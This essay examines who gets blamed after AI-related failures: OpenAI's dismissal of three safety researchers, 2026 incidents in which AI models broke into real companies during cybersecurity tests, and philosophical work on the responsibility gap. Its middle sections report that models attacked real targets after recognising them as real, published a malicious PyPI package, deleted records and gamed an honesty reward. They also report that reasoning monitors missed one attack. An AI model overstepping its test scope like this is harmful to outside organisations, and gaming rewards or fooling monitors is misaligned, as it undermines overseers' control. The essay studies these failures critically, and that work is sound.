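The main weakness is that OpenAI has published no evidence and has not described the breach. Thezvi accepts that the company could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for this, and employers often keep such matters private. But OpenAI has publicly accused three people of serious misconduct in terms too vague for them to answer.

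### The researchers' case

All three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They deny being the source for The Information, and Greenblatt denies it too. They also say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled.

The reasons they heard in conversation differed. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, without identifying what he had said wrong or when, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets. He called the grounds "pretextual", invited OpenAI to send the three specifics in writing, and predicted that it would not.

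Wang gives the most detailed account. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, she says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access so that she could help with recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she later asked. Her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September, she says, she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive at once and asked again for IT to remove her access.

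An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. That makes it harder to see what Wang did wrong, unless OpenAI believes she misused what she read, which she denies. If her account is complete, she made a slip and reported it, and OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes should have covered her.

Korbak also defends the disappearing messages. He says people across Silicon Valley treat them as basic security practice, and they do protect secrets if somebody steals or hacks a phone. A setting that someone switched on as a precaution can therefore look like concealment to an investigator.

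The course of the inquiry also gives some reason for suspicion. OpenAI began by looking for whoever had talked to The Information, but it dismissed the three for mishandling information more generally and has not publicly accused any of them of talking to the publication. A search of almost anyone's phone might turn up a breach of some company rule, so it matters whom OpenAI searched and which breaches it punished. OpenAI questioned other staff too. The charge of a pretext would look much stronger if some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, but weak if OpenAI has dismissed people with no record of criticism for the same conduct.

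According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", while OpenAI says they broke policies. Both accounts could be true. Colleagues and managers may have routinely ignored a written rule against using outside apps, particularly during an inquiry for which, by the researchers' account, OpenAI was making up procedures as it went along. Under the just-culture scheme, a shortcut that everybody takes calls for coaching and a clearer rule, and dismissal would be hard to justify unless the three had done something worse.

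### What outsiders can and cannot check

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after an internal investigation, that staff had used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, that Wang had access to an executive's inbox, and that all three had raised safety concerns. They disagree on most other important points.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
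| Did they share secrets? | They repeatedly mishandled sensitive information | They shared nothing confidential outside the company | The messages, though some have presumably deleted themselves |
| Did they have permission? | They broke clear policies | Managers, executives and board members knew of Balesni's outside work | The written policies, and records of who approved what |
| Was Signal a fair ground? | It was not approved, and was one ground among several | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | How OpenAI treated other staff who used it |
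| What did Wang do wrong? | Access to the inbox was not itself the problem | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | Her requests to IT, and the investigators' findings |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | For a breach of trust | For their work on safety | What managers wrote to each other before deciding |

The last question may not have a single answer, because managers could have found a real violation and been less willing to overlook it in people who had annoyed them for months. That would not appear in any policy document, and the managers might not have noticed it themselves.

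### Why colleagues may go quiet whichever account is true

Colleagues still at OpenAI saw three people who had criticised the company and talked to outside safety groups lose their jobs on the same afternoon. They have not seen the evidence against the three, so they have to guess what the dismissals mean for their own jobs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she used to think there was a 10% chance that OpenAI punishes its critics. She thinks a company that punishes critics would have a 30% chance of dismissing three prominent ones together, and a company that doesn't would have a 5% chance of doing so for some legitimate reason. Out of 1,000 companies that looked like OpenAI to her before the dismissals, 100 would punish critics, and 30 of those would make such dismissals. Of the other 900, 45 would make them for legitimate reasons. So 30 of the 75 companies that make such dismissals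 punish critics, and her estimate should rise from 10% to 40%. She still thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth, but most people would be careful about what they said if there were a 40% chance that it could get them fired.

Even if a researcher at OpenAI believes the company's account completely, she has a reason to avoid outsiders. OpenAI says the three crossed a clear line but has not said publicly what they did. She might have used Signal, shown an outside expert a draft with the secrets removed, or answered a question from METR more fully than she needed to. Any of these might be harmless, but she can't tell, so her safest course is to stop talking to METR. She has less reason to stop criticising the company internally, because OpenAI's account gives her nothing to fear from that.

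OpenAI has good reason to want staff to be afraid of leaking its designs, but vague grounds for dismissal also frighten them away from contacts that the company says it wants. The letter asks for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if OpenAI never explained the dismissals. Thezvi doubts that statements of support for openness will persuade anyone, since OpenAI would issue them whether it meant them or not. He thinks staff will believe the company only if it takes steps that would work against the interests of an insincere company, and if people who speak up do not suffer for it.

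Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are already afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, and the letter makes a similar claim. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, and they do not show how many staff feel this way or whether anyone has held back a warning. Thezvi noted that current staff had said nothing in public about the dismissals. They may be afraid, but they may also be following legal advice or think that OpenAI was right.

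The decisions of two experienced people that month also don't show how freely a junior researcher at OpenAI now talks to METR. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major releases, resigned in early October and published an essay calling the company's culture broken. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), Aleksander Madry, who had left in May, then came back to work on safety.

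### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

Some former employees saw the dismissals as part of a pattern. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner. He worked on its superalignment team, co-led by Jan Leike, which studied how to control very capable AI. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relays a report by The Information that, after an internal investigation, the company had accused him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking information. It was unclear at the time what they had allegedly leaked.

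Aschenbrenner says he shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI used this as a pretext to fire him because he had taken concerns about the company's security to its board. Thezvi finds his account credible, but *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* points out that the details come from Aschenbrenner himself.

Office politics is another possible explanation for Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, who reportedly played a key part in the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Transformer reports that about 95% of staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return, and that Aschenbrenner apparently did not. None of this proves that anyone held it against him, but his dismissal could have been unfair for reasons that had little to do with safety.

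In both this case and the 2026 one, OpenAI investigated a suspected leak and dismissed safety researchers who had been in touch with outsiders. The researchers insisted that they had shared nothing sensitive. Girish Sastry, a former employee, thinks the company habitually gives vague explanations and waits for people to forget. But such cases would also recur at a company with no grudge against safety researchers. Safety work benefits from outside criticism more than most product work does, so an inquiry into outside contacts will tend to catch safety researchers first, and a rule that the company applies evenly can still fall mostly on them.

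The cases differ in how much OpenAI explained. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which action he was fired for, and thezvi thinks this made it look worse, because outsiders could judge the action for themselves. He suggests this may have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, the company learned to explain less, which protects it from criticism but leaves the remaining staff less sure what they are allowed to do.

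### What has happened since

None of the three seems to have sued OpenAI or announced a new job by the end of October. It is unclear whether the board members they wrote to ever looked into the dismissals. Greenblatt, by contrast, has been hired by METR. That suggests METR did not believe he was a leaker, though it had worked closely with him and was hardly a neutral judge.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but so far that has not happened. OpenAI later announced that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff assessed its safety systems from inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

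On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three researchers shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. The answers could let outsiders compare the three researchers' treatment with that of other staff, which they currently can't do, but the letter is only a request, and OpenAI can decline to discuss individuals.

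The lawmakers also cite a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers say OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings. Constantin does not name the two employees or connect them with the three OpenAI dismissed. If the report is accurate, the tests were still not properly monitored after employees spoke up, so protecting staff from retaliation would not have been enough to fix this.

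## What happened to the people behind other failed systems

Other developers were also running dangerous tests without watching them closely enough. In the weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI reported another break-in by its own models. Irregular, which builds tests for AI developers, supplied all of these. The models were meant to attack imaginary companies on a closed network, but the network was connected to the internet, and some of the models attacked real ones.

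No report has emerged of anyone losing a job over these break-ins. Anthropic and Irregular name no employee in their accounts, and press coverage of the other two disclosures mentions none. These few cases were chosen because the companies said enough to allow a comparison, so they can't show how often employers punish researchers after a failure.

| Organisation | Cause it gave | Employee named | Known punishment | What followed |
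|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At first a misunderstanding with Irregular, later its models' behaviour as well | None | None | It paused tests, set rules for outside testers and agreed to an inquiry by METR |
| Irregular | Internet access left on by mistake, and an unlucky choice of company name | None | None | It cut internet access from its tests and kept at least two of its big customers |
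| Meta | A "misconfiguration" in Irregular's test | None | None | It said it was still gathering details |
| OpenAI | A "misconfiguration" in Irregular's test | None | None | It kept working with Irregular |

### Three break-ins and the mistakes behind them

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest description of the events. In each test, a model had to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was live.

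In the first case, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website. The model Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the imaginary company, found the real one online and broke in. It did this in four runs of the test, stealing login details and getting into a database of live records. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

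A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, found a document with instructions for the imaginary company's staff to install software that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious program, gave it that software's name and published it on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. The program stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real computers ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new software for viruses. Mythos 5 used login details from that computer to get further into the security company's systems.

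The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company through well-known weaknesses. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

These attacks were possible because somebody left the connection on, somebody wrote instructions that didn't say what was off limits, and somebody let the runs go ahead without anyone watching live. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could each have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the runs or reading the records more carefully.

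The open connection mattered most, since without it none of the models could have reached a real company. But Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* devotes much more space to the name. Irregular says that its engineering team chose the name, that it normally checks whether such names are in use, and that this time it missed a little-known website because of "human oversight". The name had nothing to do with the PyPI attack. Even so, the person who chose it is the easiest to identify from Irregular's account. Colleagues at such a small company probably know who it was, though the public doesn't.

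### Who misunderstood whom

In July, Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called it a "misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". The later wording puts the error on Irregular's side, whereas a misunderstanding involves both companies. Anthropic also said that its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents.

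That is true in the narrow sense that the models did not have to break out of Anthropic's own systems. But in the same post Anthropic calls the incidents a failure of operational security, and says that the security work it began in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The staff who organised that work were not to blame for Irregular's settings, but they could have asked whether anyone had checked them.

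Neither company has explained what the misunderstanding was. Irregular says it made internet access available unintentionally, but also that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. An engineer at Irregular may have forgotten to switch the connection off. Or Irregular may have allowed it for some tests and thought Anthropic knew, in which case the engineer may have done exactly what the job required, and the fault would lie with whoever was supposed to agree the setup with the customer.

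Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. This suggests that the old arrangements were at least partly informal. Informal arrangements make it hard for an employer to tell who made a mistake, and an employee who followed instructions may be unable to prove it.

Meta gave even less detail. According to Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company’s system*, it told the BBC that a misconfiguration was to blame and that it was still finding out more. OpenAI used the same word for the break-in during its own test at Irregular, as ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports. (ITPro also traces every incident revealed by then to Irregular, which is wrong about the Hugging Face attack.)

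"Misconfiguration" is a convenient word because it names a cause without naming anyone who should have prevented it. A developer that hires an outside tester could still check the tester's network or watch the runs itself. Anthropic at least listed the checks it had failed to make. The press reports don't cover what checks Meta or OpenAI made.

Experts differed on how forgivable the mistake was. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described keeping models off the internet as "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, thought that even a firm that followed every best practice might need new ones. Mittelsteadt's argument is more convincing in Irregular's case, because checking whether a machine is online requires no new technique. Fredrikson's defence applies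 better to the Hugging Face attack, since those agents used a flaw that was unknown at the time.

### When the fault moved from the test to the model

Anthropic first judged that the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It reasoned that the models had been told there was no internet access, so they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. It changed its mind after a longer assessment.

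For that assessment, Anthropic reran the models from various points in the recorded attacks and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did little to stop Mythos 5, although it became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the attack without what had come before, and these copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system.

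Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the model pursued its task recklessly. Opus 4.7 did better in one respect, since it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The research model did worse in the reruns than it had in July, when Anthropic contrasted it favourably with the two older models because it stopped by itself. In most of the reruns it kept attacking, so the July result may have been luck. Anthropic, which had been in a hurry to disclose, now says it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said.

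The change also affects who might deserve blame. If the tests were the problem, an investigator would look at the people who built and ran them, many of whom work at Irregular. If the models were reckless, the investigator would also have to look at the people at Anthropic who chose the training tasks and those who examined the models before release. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

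Anthropic made itself look worse by revising its account, when it could have left most of the blame with a contractor. This is good evidence that its staff could put unwelcome findings in writing. It doesn't show what would happen to someone whose own work was found to be at fault, because these findings weren't about any particular person's work.

Anthropic searched its models and training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. It saw examples in training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, which makes it less likely that the training tasks directly rewarded the habit. Anthropic's staff couldn't trace the behaviour of Mythos 5 to any one task, unlike Priya's colleagues in the invented case.

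They had more success with recklessness, although the result still doesn't identify a culprit. In an experiment that Anthropic described in August, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that other models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. They then put the model into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, where it tried to break out of its test environment and attacked other companies' simulated systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

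This is fairly strong evidence that flawed tasks can make a model more dangerous. But the researchers used all 80 together, so the experiment can't show how much any one of them contributed. If each task had a different author, all 80 could truthfully say that nobody had shown their own task did any harm. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of such behaviour, which makes it even harder to blame a task's author for an attack months later.

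### How Anthropic treated mistakes in training

Anthropic gives more detail about its staff's mistakes in training than about their part in the tests. By spring 2026, its teams were producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks for human review, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left flawed tasks in use.

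That is a mistake by identifiable people, though Anthropic doesn't name them or say whether it disciplined any of them. The remedies it describes are stricter criteria for dismissing a warning, and more work with the tasks' owners to make the warnings more accurate. This is close to how a just culture would treat at-risk behaviour. Reviewers facing a growing number of warnings, some of them false, would naturally start dismissing some too easily, and punishing one reviewer wouldn't reduce that number. A reviewer who knew that a task was dangerous and approved it anyway would be a different case, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests this happened.

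Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because a model might learn to hide what it is really doing. It traced the error to faulty settings and to messy code that had built up over time, which means that many people had contributed to the error.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the pause, it asked the people who had built the tasks to test and repair them, and it required every repaired task to pass a new review. The company flagged more than 10% of the tasks then in use. Having a task flagged was probably less embarrassing when it happened to so many colleagues at once, and the owners had time set aside for repairs. The pause was a better time to admit a fault than the middle of a training run, when doing so might hold up other people's work.

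Anthropic had made a similar sacrifice in February, when staff noticed signs of cheating in a model called Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. It doesn't say who first raised the problem or how colleagues reacted. Still, a researcher who sees the company discard work because of a warning has some reason to think the next one will be worth raising.

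Anthropic also moved many people to new jobs that spring. It put about 150 product engineers on security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet set conditions before going back, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic had begun these moves in April, months before it knew of any break-in, so they were not a reaction to the break-ins or a punishment for them.

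Anthropic said in July that it would approach the fixes for the break-ins as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture". This is generous to Irregular and also protects Anthropic's employees, since it makes the company responsible for the repairs, but it leaves open who was at fault. Anthropic says it generally checked only a sample of test records afterward, but doesn't say why it thought this was enough or whether anyone had objected.

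In August, Anthropic drew up rules for outside testers. Testers should now tell a model not to use the internet instead of only claiming that there is no access, confirm that each test has a solution, and state which systems the model may attack. Anthropic's own instructions had broken the first and last of these rules. Whoever wrote those instructions had probably followed normal practice, because Anthropic had to ask for changes from everyone who tests its unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

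METR may be able to find out more at Anthropic, which has signed an agreement for an inquiry of at least eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the break-ins and to employees, whom Anthropic will allow to share confidential information. OpenAI allowed much less. Given what Tomek Korbak says about his dismissal, the permission to speak may matter as much as the extra time, because employees who talk to METR can point to an agreement that allows it, at least if the terms are clear. METR does not seem to have published its findings yet.

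### What Irregular lost

Irregular has about 35 employees, and investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. A scandal involving three of the world's best-known AI companies could have ruined it, but StartupCafe reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with it.

Irregular's customers may have been lenient because few companies do this kind of testing, so Irregular would have been difficult to replace. Another possible reason is that the customers had also missed the problem, and Anthropic had admitted this. Irregular's engineers were better off because the company kept its contracts. A manager who has to explain a collapse in business is more likely to look for someone to dismiss.

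The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security experts who found Irregular's public explanation evasive. Irregular didn't say how many incidents had occurred, and argued that those its customers had disclosed were not really separate because they came from the same underlying issue. Alan Woodward, the professor who had objected to talk of an agent running "amok" at OpenAI, replied that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents.

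Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave three different explanations for the unlucky name. It referred to human oversight, then said the website was too obscure for its usual check to find, and later pointed out that a new website can come to match a name chosen earlier. If someone skipped part of the check, that person made a mistake. If the check could not have found the website, the person did nothing wrong and the company needs a better check. If the website appeared afterwards, the question is whether anyone was responsible for checking again. Irregular doesn't say which of these happened, so an engineer there may be taking the blame even though nobody made a mistake.

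Woodward also complained that Irregular had named nobody responsible for carrying out its improvements. A company can say which manager must make sure that every network is closed before a test, and by when, without saying who left the last one open. Outsiders would then know whom to ask if it happened again. Irregular named neither person, which protected its engineers from public blame but also let its managers avoid making a clear commitment.

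Irregular can reasonably defend the people who were supposed to notice the attacks, because even a hardworking reviewer could miss all of them. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, which can involve thousands of runs. The break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary alarms are little help, since a test of hacking ability sets them off constantly.

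But the managers who accepted those deadlines, and the customers who presumably wanted results that fast, knew how little time the reviewers would have. Justin Elze, a security executive quoted by The Record, was also unsympathetic to the defence. He said that watching what models do in a test is more or less the job, and that Irregular should have solved the problem before selling the service. That criticism of the company is fair, but it would be harsh to apply it to a reviewer who had two days to look for something nobody had warned them about.

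Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they treated the model's insistence that it was in a simulation as true. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour. So whether a person on duty could have been expected to stop the attack depends partly on which kind of monitor the company had given them.

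### Owning up to attacks that nobody had noticed

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, found the three break-ins by the next day, told Irregular and the affected companies on July 27, and went public on July 30. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) notes that two of the companies did not know about the attacks until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

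Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's in July, because Anthropic might well have kept its secret for a long time. It did have reasons besides honesty to disclose. Irregular would have to know, and had other customers to warn. Disclosing second was also easier, because OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity and Anthropic could argue at length, as it did, that its own case was milder.

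The first account was also incomplete. In July, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had stolen login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the later assessment, it says that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic may not have known about the deletions in July, only a week after it started looking, but anyone who read only the first report would have underestimated what happened to that company.

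The speed of the disclosure did not satisfy the Office of Rep. Casar. In a follow-up letter, the office pointed out that the earliest break-in Anthropic had reported, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. The complaint is more about Anthropic's monitoring of its tests than about the original mistake, and it is hard to answer, since Anthropic started looking only because another company had been caught.

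While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic staff found a set that the first search had missed. It contained evidence of a fourth break-in, which dated from January and had gone undetected for about seven months. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The fourth break-in came to light before METR's inquiry had properly begun, because Anthropic staff had to assemble the files for an outsider.

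Anthropic disclosed this break-in too, and again reported no disciplinary action. An employee there who finds a fifth break-in might reasonably expect the company to publish it. It is less clear whether the employee would feel as safe if the mistake were their own, because Anthropic has never said how it treated the people who set up these tests.

Irregular published nothing until its customers had made their own announcements. It says it waited out of respect for their processes, and contractors usually do have to keep their customers' secrets. This makes it harder for employees to speak up. An engineer who wanted to warn the public sooner would have had to reveal information belonging to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and could have been in trouble with both Irregular and the customer.

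The Record reported that Irregular did not say in its post whether it had notified the companies that the models attacked. The post now says twice that the companies were notified, but it gives no dates and doesn't explain who told whom. Irregular may have added this later, or the reporter may have thought it too vague to count. In August it was unclear whether the police or any regulator had opened an investigation, or whether the attacked companies were considering lawsuits.

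The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, handled a similar embarrassment more openly. It had deliberately given models internet access for its own tests. According to Digital Trends, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions online 19 times in 122 runs. The Record reports that the institute named the models, described the incidents, said how many there were and when it detected them, and promised an independent review. The institute says it found no harm and told the people affected. The lack of harm must have made it easier to be open. But none of those details exposes a junior employee to blame, and Irregular could have published the same kinds of details without identifying the engineer who chose the name.

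## Arguments over who deserves blame for harm nobody intended

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described mistakes by their staff, but neither has said publicly that any researcher deserved blame for the break-ins of 2026. The companies may be acting out of tact or legal caution. It may also be true that no researcher deserved blame, if a system that learns can do harm for which nobody is to blame.

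### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias uses a candle to illustrate how responsibility follows control. If you burn down your house while using the candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator takes over responsibility along with control. Matthias holds that people can justly be blamed only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.

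Matthias argues that the usual way of assigning blame no longer fits machines that learn. In one example, an office elevator that adapts to traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. The elevator has changed its own settings since it was installed, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay. Nobody can find the fault by reading the program either. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an error no longer shows that a programmer made a mistake. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody is to blame for some of what they do.

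This shows only that the maker's foresight is incomplete. Matthias considers a manufacturer who knows that 97% of its elevators run close to their best, and he dismisses this knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that a given elevator won't fail. But blame doesn't require such a guarantee. We blame drunk drivers for driving even though most of them get home safely. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling the elevator without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different point. For an AI developer it is close to the main point, because the dispute is usually about the choice to run or release the system at all.

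Some harms would remain even if everyone had taken reasonable care. In Matthias's own example, which doesn't involve a learning system, a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society absorbs the cost. So accidents that are nobody's fault are not new, and the worry about learning systems is mostly that they will make such accidents more frequent and more serious.

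### Sparrow's killer robots

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) considers a much worse case, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not mistaken its target, and it has reasons for the attack, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try.

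The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrongly, and a weapon that learns and decides for itself will sometimes do what its programmers did not intend. Sparrow compares them to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft is easier to blame, because an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this reasoning is good enough for existing weapons, but that blaming the officer becomes unfair as the weapon takes over more of the decision. As for blaming the machine itself, he argues that nobody can punish a machine unless it can suffer in a way that would move us.

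He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't control but are too young to deserve punishment for them.

Matthias thinks we can't do without learning machines. Sparrow thinks an army should not use a weapon if there is typically nobody to hold responsible for the people it kills, because the army owes even its enemies the respect of having someone answer for their deaths. He allows for occasional accidents for which nobody is responsible.

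The comparison with parents whose children have left home fits an AI test badly, because the developer still controls the agents. It chose what to reward, runs the computers and can switch them off. Sparrow's point about respect applies better. Hugging Face had accepted none of the risk of OpenAI's test, and one OpenAI team could not have accepted it on Hugging Face's behalf by warning another.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to today's AI agents, holding that because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an agent, it may commit a crime for which no one is responsible. But blame doesn't require complete control. A driver on an icy road lacks it and still deserves blame for speeding. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experimental evidence against such a gap, though the experiments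 tested whom people blame, not Matthias's question of whom they should blame.

### A researcher who trusts a barrier that fails

Suppose a researcher called Lena tests how well a model can hack. She switches off the safeguards that her company uses in its products, because she would learn little about the model's abilities if it refused to hack. She trusts a barrier that another team has built between the test and the internet, but it has a flaw that nobody knows about. The model finds the flaw and attacks a stranger's servers.

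The obvious place to look for fault is Lena's decision to run the test, since she didn't choose the attack. If she knew the model was unpredictable, she had a reason to take more care, so she can't use its unpredictability as an excuse.

A single barrier is riskier than it looks when a test has many runs. If the barrier fails in one run in 1,000, and the product safeguards would prevent 99% of the attacks that would otherwise follow, the chance of at least one attack over 5,000 independent runs is about 5% with the safeguards on and more than 99% with them off. Lena wouldn't have had these figures, but she would have known that she was removing one of two protections and then running the model thousands of times.

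That doesn't make Lena reckless. Somebody has to find out what a model can do before the public gets it, and the test may have been worth some risk. Much depends on what she had heard about the barrier. She had good reason to trust it if the team that built it had tried it against a capable model and told her that it held, but little reason if she knew that agents had got past it a week earlier and that the repair had taken a day. OpenAI's managers were in a similar position when they restarted testing on July 7. The same questions apply to whoever told Lena that the barrier was safe and whoever approved a test with only one barrier.

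Lena could deserve blame even if nobody could have foreseen this particular attack, just as a camper who leaves a fire burning in a dry forest is to blame for the damage without knowing which house will burn. It is harder to decide how broadly to describe the danger she should have foreseen. Most people in the field knew that models look for ways to cheat, but if that were enough, researchers would deserve blame for almost anything a model did, and requiring them to foresee every detail would excuse almost everyone. A fair description is probably somewhere in between, for example that a model told to hack might hack something outside the test. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins, which gave Lena clear warning of that danger. She may have had warning much earlier, if Helen Toner is right that developers had long expected such an incident.

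Harm is harder to foresee when agents interact. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers, but the paper does not settle how to divide it. Lena could watch one agent for weeks and still not know what a thousand would do once they could leave each other notes. This limits what she could foresee, but it is also a good reason to keep agents apart or start with a small group, so it excuses her less if she started with a thousand.

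In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Sparrow's critics Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens agree with him that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. But they think a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for what the robots do, whether or not that person is at fault, an arrangement they call a "blank check".

This suits a chief executive better than it suits Lena. An executive can refuse to sign or insist on a second barrier first. If a manager asks Lena to sign the form, she can hardly say no, and her signature will mostly make her easier to blame. When someone accepts responsibility, the victim learns who will answer for the harm and perhaps who will pay, which may be most of what the victim wants. Accepting responsibility doesn't show that anyone acted badly.

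Blame depends partly on what philosophers call moral luck. If two researchers run the same test with the same precautions and the barrier fails for only one of them, nobody will ask about the other's choices. A company that followed David Marx's rule of judging the choice and not the result would also have to question people whose tests had gone well, and few of them would welcome that.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability

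Even when somebody deserves blame, it can be hard to find out who. Helen Nissenbaum's warning about "bugs" was part of her 1996 list of four barriers to accountability. Unlike Matthias, she was concerned that fewer people would answer for harm they were to blame for, sometimes because they were honestly puzzled and sometimes because they were evading responsibility.

The problem of many hands is the barrier most visible in the 2026 cases. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* credits the name to the political scientist Dennis Thompson. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, Nissenbaum found the problem at several levels. No one person in a company makes all the decisions about a program. Separate groups write its parts, often using other people's software. The program also depends on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault too. The people closest to the harm are often not the ones who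 made the important decision.

Cooper and colleagues think tracing harm through all this is a solvable technical problem. That seems optimistic for training, since Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed tasks showed that the tasks together made a model more dangerous, but not which ones mattered. Tracing should be easier between companies. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests specifying in detail what each agent promises to do, so that an investigator can locate a failure. Irregular's plan to document each test's setup with its customers applies the same idea to companies.

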